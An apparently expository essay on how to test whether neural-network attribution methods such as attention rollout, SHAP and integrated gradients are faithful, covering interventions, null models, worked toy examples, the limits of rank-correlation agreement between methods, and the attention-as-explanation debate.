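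The size of an effect depends on the choice of output. Suppose the logit difference falls by 2 in each of two sentences, from 8 to 6 in the first and from 1 to −1 in the second. The probability of the singular drops from 0.9997 to 0.9975 in the first sentence and from 0.73 to 0.27 in the second. The choice can also change how effects within a sentence rank by magnitude. Starting from a logit difference of 1, a rise to 3 is a larger change than a fall to −0.5, but the rise increases the probability of the singular by 0.22, while the fall reduces it by 0.35.

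A claim based on rollout scores alone can predict only the order of the effects. The scores are never negative, so they don't predict signs. They also have no units, so predicting size would need an extra rule for converting a score of 0.54 into a change in logits.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to estimate, the interventions that define it, and the hypotheses that their evidence can't distinguish. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If editing the activations in a layer changes how often the model refuses, this supports the claim that edits there affect refusals under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new kinds of attack.

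A result found on one kind of text may not hold on another. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to refusals that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that did not generalise to web text. Similarly, a good average for rollout over test sentences is weak evidence about any one sentence, although attribution scores are meant to explain single outputs. A user who cares about one sentence can rerun the model on it with the replacement in place.

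A claim that a pruned network matches the original is also incomplete without the strength of the intervention, such as the probability of replacing each neuron's value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a pruned copy that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test replaced the values of some remaining neurons with their values on another image, made the same replacements in the original network, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed in an estimated 99.0% of cases when the replacement probability was 0.1 per neuron, and in 68.9% when it was 0.5.

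A tolerance is useful only if the analyst runs enough tests to tell whether the result falls within it. By Asiaee's simplest bound, estimating an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes 738 tests. This holds only if the analyst fixes the number of tests beforehand. An analyst who checks after every hundred tests and stops when the results look favourable needs a different calculation, which Asiaee also provides.

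The null is the result we would expect if the claimed mechanism were absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. It recommends running the same analysis on networks that lack the supposed mechanism, and it lists several ways to build them. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block tests whether the result depends on that block. Twenty random copies can be enough, because a trained network no different from them would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, just under 5%.

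Finally, the analyst should decide what would count as failure before seeing any results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies the mechanisms of small transformers, argues that setting a numerical threshold in advance prevents a researcher from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. The paper credits its thresholds with exposing several failures, including that a common shortcut for estimating the effects of activation patching correlated negatively with the measured effects near the end of training.

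Abnar and Zuidema specified several of these details in 2020. They replaced each token in turn with the unknown-word token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct class, using 2,000 test sentences. However, they compared rollout with raw attention instead of a null, and they set no minimum correlation that rollout had to reach.

### A definition with two conditions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes some of these choices in its definition of faithfulness. The paper presents Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs trained to be interpretable.

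The definition's first condition, agreement, compares the measured change in the output logit, $\Delta\ell$, with the change that the scores predict, $\hat{\Delta}\ell$. For a chosen tolerance $\xi$,

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

The prediction must come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input. A fair test also uses changes that did not go into the scores. Otherwise leave-one-out would pass automatically, since its score for a token is the measured effect of removing that token. The leave-one-out scores for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) fail a fair test for any tolerance below 1, because they predict a drop of 2 when both features are set to zero, but the product drops by only 1.

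The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training covered inputs like the altered ones. The Guide Labs team argues that common replacement values, such as zero vectors and random tokens, give a model inputs it never learned to handle. The measured change then reflects how the model extrapolates rather than what the feature did. Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct text in which a varying share of the tokens has been replaced by a mask token, so its training covers masked inputs. Edits to internal values are valid when they keep those values within the range that occurs in ordinary runs.

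This is stricter than the rollout claim in the table above, because it requires predicting the size of the effect and using a replacement value the model saw in training. Rollout can't predict the size without a rule for converting its scores into logits. Most models trained only to predict the next token have no such replacement value, because their training includes no masked inputs.

The definition is looser in other respects. It doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for every input or only on average. It also includes no null. If most replacements move the logit by less than 0.3, a method that scores every token at zero will usually stay within a tolerance of 0.5. A mask can also be valid without being neutral. A model that has learned to fill in masks can often guess the missing word, so masking a predictable word may change little even if the model uses the word when it is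 there.

### Intervening on the two-token example

In the two-token example from the previous section, rollout assigned scores of 0.46 to token 1 and 0.54 to token 2 for position 1. It computed these scores from the attention weights alone. Testing them also requires token vectors and a rule for what the attention heads pass on.

Let $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. Keep the attention weights fixed at their earlier values, and leave out normalisation and the feed-forward blocks. In both layers, let the value and output matrices together copy the first entry of a vector and set the second to zero, so they send token 2 to $(0, 0)$. Including the residual connection, the first layer produces

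$$\text{position 1:}\quad (1,0) + 0.2\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,0) = (1.2,\ 0)$$
$$\text{position 2:}\quad (0,1) + 0.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,0) = (0.5,\ 1)$$

and the second layer gives position 1 its final vector:

$$(1.2,0) + 0.2\,(1.2,0) + 0.8\,(0.5,0) = (1.84,\ 0)$$

Replacing token 2 with $(0, 3)$, which the matrices also send to zero, changes position 2 after the first layer from $(0.5, 1)$ to $(0.5, 3)$. The second layer discards the 3 just as it discarded the 1, so position 1 still ends at $(1.84, 0)$. The intervention effect is exactly zero, while rollout's score for token 2 is 0.54 in both runs.

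Position 1 draws on position 2 in the second layer with a weight of 0.8, but receives only the 0.5 that position 2 had received from token 1. If the matrices had copied both entries, the final vector would have been $1.84x_1 + 2.16x_2$, and the shares would have matched rollout's 0.46 and 0.54. With the actual matrices, replacing token 1 with a zero vector reduces the final vector to $(0, 0)$, so token 1 accounts for the entire final vector.

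The very weak version of the claim survives this, because a defender can say that token 2 mattered in the sense of attracting attention. The weak version also survives, because rollout may still give high scores to important tokens in other networks. The average version fails, because replacing the top-scoring token had no effect. The strong version fails because rollout gets the order wrong. It ranks token 2 first, but only token 1 had an effect, so Kendall's tau is −1. Any rule that converts 0.54 into a predicted change larger than the tolerance also fails.

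ALTI, the rival in the strong version of the claim, does better but is not exact. Its formula takes account of the vectors that the heads pass on, and it gives token 1 about 0.86 and token 2 about 0.14, which is the correct order. Token 2 gets 0.14 because, by ALTI's measure, it makes up two thirds of position 2's vector, and ALTI credits it with two thirds of whatever position 1 later takes from position 2.

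This can happen without freezing the attention weights by hand. Suppose every vector has extra entries that record its position, and the heads compute their weights from those entries only. Token 2 and its replacement occupy the same position, so replacing the token doesn't change the weights in an ordinary run.

One small network can refute a claim about all transformers, but not the claim in the table, which concerns one trained model and its test sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it too easy to disprove an explanation method by counterexample, and favour graded judgements of faithfulness instead.

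### When a failed test has another explanation

A prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the claim being tested, for example that the replacement value is harmless, so a failed prediction may mean that one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A defender of rollout can reasonably raise it in reply to the two-token test. The heads read only the first entry, which is the same in the replacement $(0, 3)$ as in token 2, so the test changed nothing they could pass on.

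With $(2, 1)$ as the replacement, position 1 ends at $(6.16, 0)$ instead of $(1.84, 0)$, a change of 4.32. This is larger than the 1.84 from zeroing token 1, so the effects now match rollout's order. An analyst who tried only this replacement would have reported a success, even though token 2 added nothing to the original vector. A bad replacement value can therefore make a false claim pass the test or a true one fail it.

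To check whether a claim failed because of the replacement value, the analyst can vary that value and keep the rest of the test the same. For a real model, the analyst can try the unknown-word token, a mask token, an average vector and words from other sentences. These replacements have different faults, so if the claim fails with all of them, the replacement value is probably not the cause. If it fails with only one, the result is better evidence about that replacement than about rollout. Anyone who still attributes the failure to the replacement value should name one under which the claim ought to hold, so that others can try it.

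Setting the value matrix to zero in the two-token network removes the assumption altogether, because the heads then pass nothing between positions. No replacement for token 2 can affect position 1, even if it changes the attention weights, and this remains true when normalisation and feed-forward blocks are restored. Rollout uses only the attention weights, so it still gives token 2 a score of 0.54 on the original input. This refutes the average version as a claim about all transformers, regardless of the replacement value.

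Varying one assumption under a single set of conditions can miss a problem. Asiaee varied both the swap probability and the measure of disagreement between two networks. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, three measures gave fidelity estimates between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping margins of error. At 0.5, counting how often the networks' answers differed gave 0.674, while a measure based on the predicted probabilities gave 0.578, and the margins no longer overlapped. Comparing the measures only at low swap probabilities would have suggested that the choice of measure makes no difference. Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of interventions, from weak to strong.

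Jacovi and Goldberg identify another common assumption behind tests that erase parts of the input, which is that features contribute independently. If two words carry the same information, replacing either one may change nothing because the other is still there. Replacing both together tests for this redundancy. Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar case in which ablating neurons one at a time suggested that selective neurons were no more important than others, but when Amjad and colleagues ablated many together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

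Sometimes varying the same experiment is not enough. Ablating a neuron in a trained network shows what happens when the network loses something it learned to rely on, but not whether it needed to learn it. In separate work, Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some classes more than others. They found that the networks largely did not need it, and that reducing it sometimes improved their performance. This method avoids the assumptions behind ablation, but a network that learned to do without selective neurons may work differently from one that has them.

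## Why agreement between rankings is weak evidence

To test an attribution method by intervention, an analyst has to choose a replacement value, an output, a tolerance and a null, and a critic can dispute each choice. Comparing two methods is much easier, because the analyst only has to compute both sets of scores on the same inputs and report a rank correlation. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and urge researchers to stop judging attention-based explanations by it.

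Written out, the argument is:

1. Method B is faithful.
2. Method A ranks the features in much the same order as B.
3. So method A is faithful.

The conclusion also requires that any method whose ranking resembles a faithful method's is itself faithful. This premise usually goes unstated, and few people would defend it as a strict rule. It is more reasonable to say that agreement makes A more likely to be faithful, but then we need to know how much more likely.

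### The reference is usually another attribution method

If two attribution methods, A and B, produce identical rankings, and we judge methods only by their rankings, then A and B are either both right or both wrong. Even perfect agreement can't give A better support than B has, and agreement with an unfaithful B is evidence against A. For example, gradient times input scores an influential feature at zero on functions that flatten out, such as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, and a new method that matched it on those functions would have the same fault.

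Ju and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, so comparing another method with it measures how similar the two methods are. This is true even though leave-one-out scores are measured intervention effects, which makes them look like a safer reference. Ju and colleagues extend the objection to all tests that alter words in order of their scores and record how the prediction changes, because each way of altering words amounts to another attribution method.

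To show this, they compared three methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg averages over the replacements for that word that BERT predicts are likely. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything outside it with padding tokens. The table shows the results of three tests, where higher scores are better.

| How the test alters the sentence | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
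|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes high-scoring words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces high-scoring words with BERT's suggestions | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads low-scoring words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method ranks first on the test that most resembles its own procedure. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods. That seems too strong when a claim specifies the intervention. For example, leave-one-out directly measures the effect of deleting one word, so it needs no further validation as a test of whether A's scores predict that effect. But if the claim is that A shows which words the model relied on, deletion is only one of several ways to measure reliance, and the table shows that the choice of measure can change which method ranks first.

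Neely and colleagues object that evaluating methods by agreement assumes that one ideal ranking exists and that every good method should recover it. Different scores can each be correct by their own definitions, even for a function as simple as $\min(x_1, x_2)$, so a faithful method can disagree with a faithful reference. Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition for the task at hand, but that tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

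### Methods can agree because they share ingredients

Some attribution methods agree because their formulas are equivalent under certain conditions. Sarpong and Commey list several such pairs. For instance, on a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input. Their scores therefore have a correlation of 1 on any such network, regardless of what it has learned.

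Methods that multiply a slope by the size of the input can rank features the same way even when their slopes differ. Suppose three features have the values 100, 10 and 1. Multiplying each by any slope between 1 and 9 leaves them in that order, because the first product is at least 100, the second is between 10 and 90, and the third is at most 9. Two methods that estimate quite different slopes in that range would therefore have a rank correlation of 1. So would the attributions for two unrelated networks with slopes in that range, even if one network's slopes were random.

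Features that both methods score at zero can inflate the correlation even more. For example, two methods might both give 900 of 1,000 features a score of zero and the other 100 positive scores. If the methods order those 100 at random and independently of each other, Spearman's rho will still average 0.996, with tied features sharing their average rank. Nearly all of the correlation comes from agreement on which features score zero. If those are just the features absent from the input, we could have identified them by looking at the input.

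Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, avoid part of this problem by leaving out features with zero weight. They took features of the language model GPT-2 Small from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero values, and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict a film review's sentiment from 116 of them. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none of them correlated above 0.28 with how much changing each feature affected GPT-2's own output.

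The three methods all explained the same output of the same probe, and they measured each feature relative to its average over the same 100 training examples. The gap between the correlations doesn't prove that the methods were unfaithful to the probe, because the effects came from GPT-2. The scores might describe the probe well while the probe describes GPT-2 badly. But anyone who took the agreement as evidence about GPT-2 would have been misled, at least for this model, layer and task.

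Results from Neely and colleagues also suggest that agreement between rankings depends more on shared computation than on a shared goal. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP values, but Grad-SHAP's implementation builds on integrated gradients, while Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, Grad-SHAP's average Kendall's tau with integrated gradients was between 0.39 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. With Deep-SHAP, it was only 0.04 to 0.18.

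### How far agreement should move an opinion

The strength of any evidence depends on how often we would see it if the claim were false. Let $F$ mean that a method is faithful and $G$ that it agrees with the reference. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(F \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(G \mid F)\,P(F) + P(G \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a method has a 50% chance of being faithful before we compare it with the reference. Suppose also that 90% of faithful methods agree with the reference, and that 70% of unfaithful methods do too because of shared gradients, baselines and input sizes. Out of 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful methods, 90 and 70 would agree, so 90 of the 160 that agree would be faithful. Agreement therefore raises the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to only 56%.

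Suppose that an intervention test passes 90% of faithful methods and 10% of unfaithful ones. Of the 100 methods that pass, 90 are faithful, so a pass raises the probability that a method is faithful from 50% to 90%. Matching that would take nine independent agreements at the earlier rates. Agreement with nine references that share the same gradients is much weaker evidence, because those references aren't independent.

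Interventions don't automatically have such good error rates. In the two-token example, replacing token 2 with $(2, 1)$ made a false claim about rollout look true, and a test that relied on such replacements could easily pass most unfaithful methods. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the two rates. An analyst can widen this gap for an intervention test by trying several replacement values and by running the test on networks that should fail it. Adding more methods to a table of correlations does little to widen the gap if those methods are computed from the same quantities.

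The same calculation explains why a statistically significant rank correlation can be poor evidence of faithfulness. The usual significance test measures how often two random orders would agree this well. With five features, 8 of the 120 possible orders, or just under 7%, have a correlation of at least 0.8 with a given reference. If unfaithful methods ranked features at random, agreement would raise the probability of faithfulness from 50% to about 93%. But they compute their rankings from the same network and the same input, so a significant correlation only rules out random ranking, which was unlikely to begin with.

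### Correlation does not carry over

Suppose method B's scores correlate at 0.5 with measured intervention effects, and method A's scores correlate at 0.8 with B's. A's correlation with the effects can then lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, so its agreement with B does not show that A predicts the effects fairly well.

The essay *When is correlation transitive* derives the bound in a few lines. Rescale the three lists, $A$, $B$ and the effects $E$, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then split $A$ and $E$ into a part that follows $B$ and a remainder that has no correlation with $B$:

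$$A = r_{AB}\,B + \sqrt{1 - r_{AB}^2}\;U, \qquad E = r_{BE}\,B + \sqrt{1 - r_{BE}^2}\;V$$

Here $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between $A$ and $B$, and the remainders $U$ and $V$ also have a variance of 1. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$r_{AE} = r_{AB}\,r_{BE} + c\,\sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BE}^2)}$$

where $c$ is the correlation between $U$ and $V$. It can be anything from −1 to 1, so

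$$r_{AB}\,r_{BE} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BE}^2)} \;\le\; r_{AE} \;\le\; r_{AB}\,r_{BE} + \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{BE}^2)}$$

With correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.40 and the square root is 0.52. The unknown $c$ measures whether A departs from B in the same places and in the same direction as the effects do. A might correct B's mistakes or add new ones, and the two known correlations don't show which.

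The bound applies to Spearman's rho because rho is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ranks. It leaves real room even in short lists, as five features show:

| Ranks | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Correlation with B | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Method A | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
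| Effects in one network | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Effects in another network | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An analyst who knew only that A agrees with B at 0.8, and B with the effects at 0.5, couldn't tell the first network, where A is useless, from the second, where A is excellent. For long lists without ties, A's correlation with the effects can fall anywhere in the range that the other two correlations allow, because Devroye and Letac (2010), in *Copulas in three dimensions with prescribed correlations*, prove that three uniformly distributed variables can have any mathematically possible set of correlations.

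A is certain to correlate positively with the effects only if $r_{AB}$ and $r_{BE}$ are both positive and $r_{AB}^2 + r_{BE}^2 > 1$. If B correlates with the effects at 0.5, A has to correlate with B above 0.87. The essay shows that $r_{AE}$ averages $r_{AB}\,r_{BE}$, here 0.4, if the three lists are otherwise random. Methods that share components don't produce otherwise random lists, so this average is a sensible guess only for someone who knows nothing else about them.

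Kendall's tau limits the third correlation to a narrower range than rho does. In the table, A and B order 2 of the 10 pairs of features differently, and B and the effects differ on 3. A and the effects must therefore differ on at least 1 pair and at most 5, so their tau is between 0 and 0.8. If the two known taus were 0.8 and 0.5, the third would be between 0.3 and 0.7. Agreement is no safer in practice, though, because tau is usually smaller than rho for the same two lists. With taus of 0.6 and 0.35, the third can be as low as −0.05.

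Averaging over inputs can also hide disagreement. Researchers usually report one mean correlation for a whole dataset, and a mean of 0.8 over 100 sentences could come from 90 identical rankings and 10 exactly reversed ones. Someone who wants an explanation for one of those 10 sentences can't tell from the mean that the rankings disagree on it.

### What a ranking leaves out

Even a perfect rank correlation with a validated reference would not be enough for some purposes, because a ranking discards the sizes of the scores. For example, three features with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 have the same ranking if their scores are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, but the first set attributes almost all of the output to one feature, while the second attributes it about equally to all three.

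Rank correlation also gives the same weight to every place in the list, although users mostly care about the top. If we move the most important word in A's ranking of a 30-word sentence to the bottom and leave the others in order, the correlation between the two rankings is still $1 - 6/31$, or 0.81. But if two methods pick the same two words as most important, in the same order, and rank the other 28 at random, their correlation averages only 0.19. Neely and colleagues show a real case of this kind, a film-review sentence in which almost every method highlighted the word "technically" but the average tau was 0.01.

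Rankings also often omit the direction of an effect. Analysts who want to know how much each feature mattered commonly rank by absolute value, which treats a score of −2 like a score of 2. Xie and Al-Moubayed had to do this for the probe in their agreement comparison because one of the measures they included has no sign. Two methods could then produce identical rankings even if a word raises the output according to one and lowers it according to the other.

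The hardest loss to notice is that of interactions, because here the scores themselves have already discarded the information. Consider two functions at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero for every feature:

$$f = x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3, \qquad g = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.6\,x_3$$

For inputs of 0 or 1, the first part of $f$ equals 1 only if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are present, while the first part of $g$ equals 1 if either is. Both functions equal 1.6 at the input.

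Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $f$ and $g$ the same attributions. For integrated gradients, at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $t$ for $f$ and $1 - t$ for $g$, and both slopes average ½ along the path. For Shapley values, adding $x_1$ to $f$ raises the output by 1 if $x_2$ is already present and by 0 otherwise, while adding it to $g$ raises the output by 1 only if $x_2$ is absent. Since $x_2$ comes before $x_1$ in half of the possible orders, $x_1$ gets ½ in both functions. Under both methods, $x_2$ also gets ½ and $x_3$ gets 0.6.

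| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Drop from deleting one feature | 1, 1, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Rank correlation of the scores with these drops | −1 | 1 |

In $f$, deleting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ destroys the product, so both matter more than $x_3$. In $g$, either one can stand in for the other, so deleting just one changes nothing. The two methods agree perfectly on both functions, yet their common ranking is exactly wrong about single deletions in $f$ and exactly right in $g$. (Tied features share their average rank here. Kendall's tau gives the same values if one leaves out the tied pair.)

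Gradient times input gives 1, 1 and 0.6 for $f$ and 0, 0 and 0.6 for $g$, which match the deletion effects. An analyst who rejected the method that disagreed with the other two would reject the only one that predicts the effects of single deletions here.

This doesn't show that integrated gradients or Shapley values are wrong. Both methods guarantee completeness, and their scores do add up to 1.6 for each function, but neither is guaranteed to predict the effect of a single deletion.

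The result also depends on the intervention, since deleting two features at a time reverses it. The scores then sum to 1.0 for the pair $x_1, x_2$ and to 1.1 for either pair that includes $x_3$. The drops in $f$ are 1 and 1.6, so the correlation between sums and drops is 1. In $g$ they are 1 and 0.6, so it is −1. This calculation is a small example of faithfulness correlation, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes. The measure compares summed scores with measured drops instead of with another method's scores. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree to the same extent throughout, so their agreement can't show which of these tests they would pass.

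### Where comparing methods is useful

Agreement is good evidence when theory requires it. On a linear probe, integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP must give identical scores if they measure each feature from the same average. Xie and Al-Moubayed present the resulting correlation of 1 only as a check on their software, since a lower value would have revealed a bug. Comparing the scores themselves is a stricter check than comparing ranks, because scores on the wrong scale can still give the correct ranking. Neither comparison detects an error that all the methods share, such as explaining the wrong logit.

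Agreement can also justify using a faster approximation. For a model with few features, an analyst can compute exact Shapley values and check a sampling method against them. The exact values are the right reference here because the only question is how accurately the method approximates them. If tests have also shown that the exact values predict intervention effects, this agreement gives a useful lower bound on the approximation's correlation with those effects. For example, if the exact values correlate with the effects at 0.8, an approximation that correlates with the exact values at 0.95 must correlate with the effects at 0.57 or more. At 0.99, the lower bound rises to 0.71. The guarantee covers only the kinds of input on which the analyst checked both correlations.

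Disagreement is harder to interpret. At the earlier rates, disagreeing with the reference would lower a method's probability of being faithful from 50% to 25%. But those rates assume that faithful methods almost always agree with the reference, which is doubtful if they measure different things. If only 50% of faithful methods and 40% of unfaithful ones agree with it, disagreement lowers the probability only to about 45%.

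Sarpong and Commey hold that disagreement between attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and other main choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which integrated gradients with a zero baseline and with a mean baseline could give most features scores of opposite sign, for the same model and input. Both sets of scores can be correct, because they compare the input with different baselines.

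When two methods share a baseline, disagreement between them can reveal something about the network. If gradient times input and integrated gradients differ on a feature, the network's slope for that feature must change somewhere between the baseline and the input, as it does for the function that flattens out at 1. If two methods aim at the same quantity and disagree, at least one of them is wrong. In the tests on DistilBERT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had an agreement of at most 0.18. If both were estimating the same SHAP values, then on every dataset at least one of them had an average tau of 0.59 or less with the correct values. To find out which one, an analyst would have to compute exact values on some short sentences.

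## Cases where agreement between rankings served as the test

By 2019, researchers often presented a heat map of attention weights as the reason for a language model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared the weights with two other kinds of score, gradients and leave-one-out, and concluded that attention mostly failed as an explanation. Other researchers then used the same comparison to support new attention-based scores, by showing that these agreed better with gradients than raw attention did.

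### Attention weights against gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector at each position. A single attention layer gives each position a weight, and the classifier takes the weighted sum of the vectors as input. With only one attention layer, there is no need to trace attention across layers, but each vector already contains information about the surrounding words.

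For every test input, they ranked the words by attention weight, by the size of the gradient, and by how much the predicted probabilities changed when they deleted the word. They repeated this with a simpler network in which each vector depends on only one word. The table gives the average Kendall's tau for five of their datasets, or a range where the two classes differed.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
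|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records (diabetes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A tau of 0.44 means the two rankings order 72% of word pairs the same way, while a tau of 0.05 means they agree on about 53%, barely better than chance. Statistical significance was a poor guide to the strength of the correlation. At least 99% of the correlations with gradients were significant for full reviews, which average 179 words, but fewer than 60% were for single sentences, which average 19 words, even though the mean correlation was slightly higher for the sentences.

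Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. This agreement doesn't establish that attention is wrong. The leave-one-out results alone support a narrower conclusion. Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of deleting a word, and attention weights in these BiLSTMs predicted that effect poorly. Jain and Wallace warn against treating either reference as "ground truth", and they admit that how strong the correlation ought to be is subjective.

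The high correlations in the last column are partly built in. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients. If $\alpha_s$ is the weight on position $s$, $h_s$ the vector there, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ the function that turns the result into a probability, then

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_s \alpha_s h_s\Bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t} = \sigma' \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

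In the simpler network, $h_s$ depends only on word $s$, so only one term of the sum remains, and the gradient for word $t$, used as the reference score, is the attention weight $\alpha_t$ times another factor. In a BiLSTM, every $h_s$ depends on every word, so the sum blends all the weights. This can't be the whole explanation, because leave-one-out scores don't contain the attention weight as a factor, and attention still agreed with them more in the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect that BiLSTM attention is misleading because the weights apply to vectors that mix information from different words, while a heat map displays them over single words.

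In their other experiment, they intervened on the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each input 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. Many inputs gave similar results. The clearest exception was records that the network classified as diabetic. In these, a few words are nearly decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

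### The dispute over altered weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the correlation results convincing but objected to the interventions. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights separately for each input, although a trained network computes its weights from the text and learns them together with all its other parameters. Nobody had shown that any network would produce the altered weights. Unnatural replacement values raise the same worry, and Jain and Wallace had conceded that their weights might be unlikely under the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a classifier reduces a review of 179 words to one number, so it is no surprise that many different weightings produce the same number. They argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one.

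They then ran their own tests. They trained networks with equal attention weights on every position to find out whether the tasks needed attention at all. To test the adversary fairly, they trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions while attending to different words. They also imposed each set of attention weights on a small network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights were useful there. The table shows F1 scores, which measure classification performance, with 1 being perfect.

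| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Small network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Small network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
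| Small network, weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Small network, weights from the BiLSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Equal attention weights lowered F1 only slightly on SST and even less on two news datasets, by 0.004 and 0.008. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the news datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these, 20 Newsgroups, but their correlations on the other, AG News, were 0.32 to 0.42, much like those on datasets where attention helped. An unneeded attention layer therefore doesn't by itself explain a low correlation.

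The networks trained to attend differently partly support Jain and Wallace. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69. The networks in the table average between 0.58 and 0.65, yet on three of the four datasets their F1 is within 0.02 of the original network's. On diabetes, a network with a divergence of 0.41 matched the original's F1 of 0.775. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such networks exist, but they found that searching input by input had made attention look considerably easier to manipulate than it is. They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points. The attention weights barely changed on SST, but for records without diabetes they varied so much between runs that the weights of the network trained to attend differently looked less remarkable.

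Their strongest evidence in favour of attention comes from the small network. Weights from the original BiLSTM helped it more than weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights harmed it badly on SST and IMDb. This shows that the original weights carry information about which words bear on the answer, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A list of sentiment words from a dictionary might guide the small network just as well, despite having no connection with the BiLSTM. The IMDb adversary also reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights that were poor guides for the small network, so weights can be useless to another model and still contribute to the predictions of their own.

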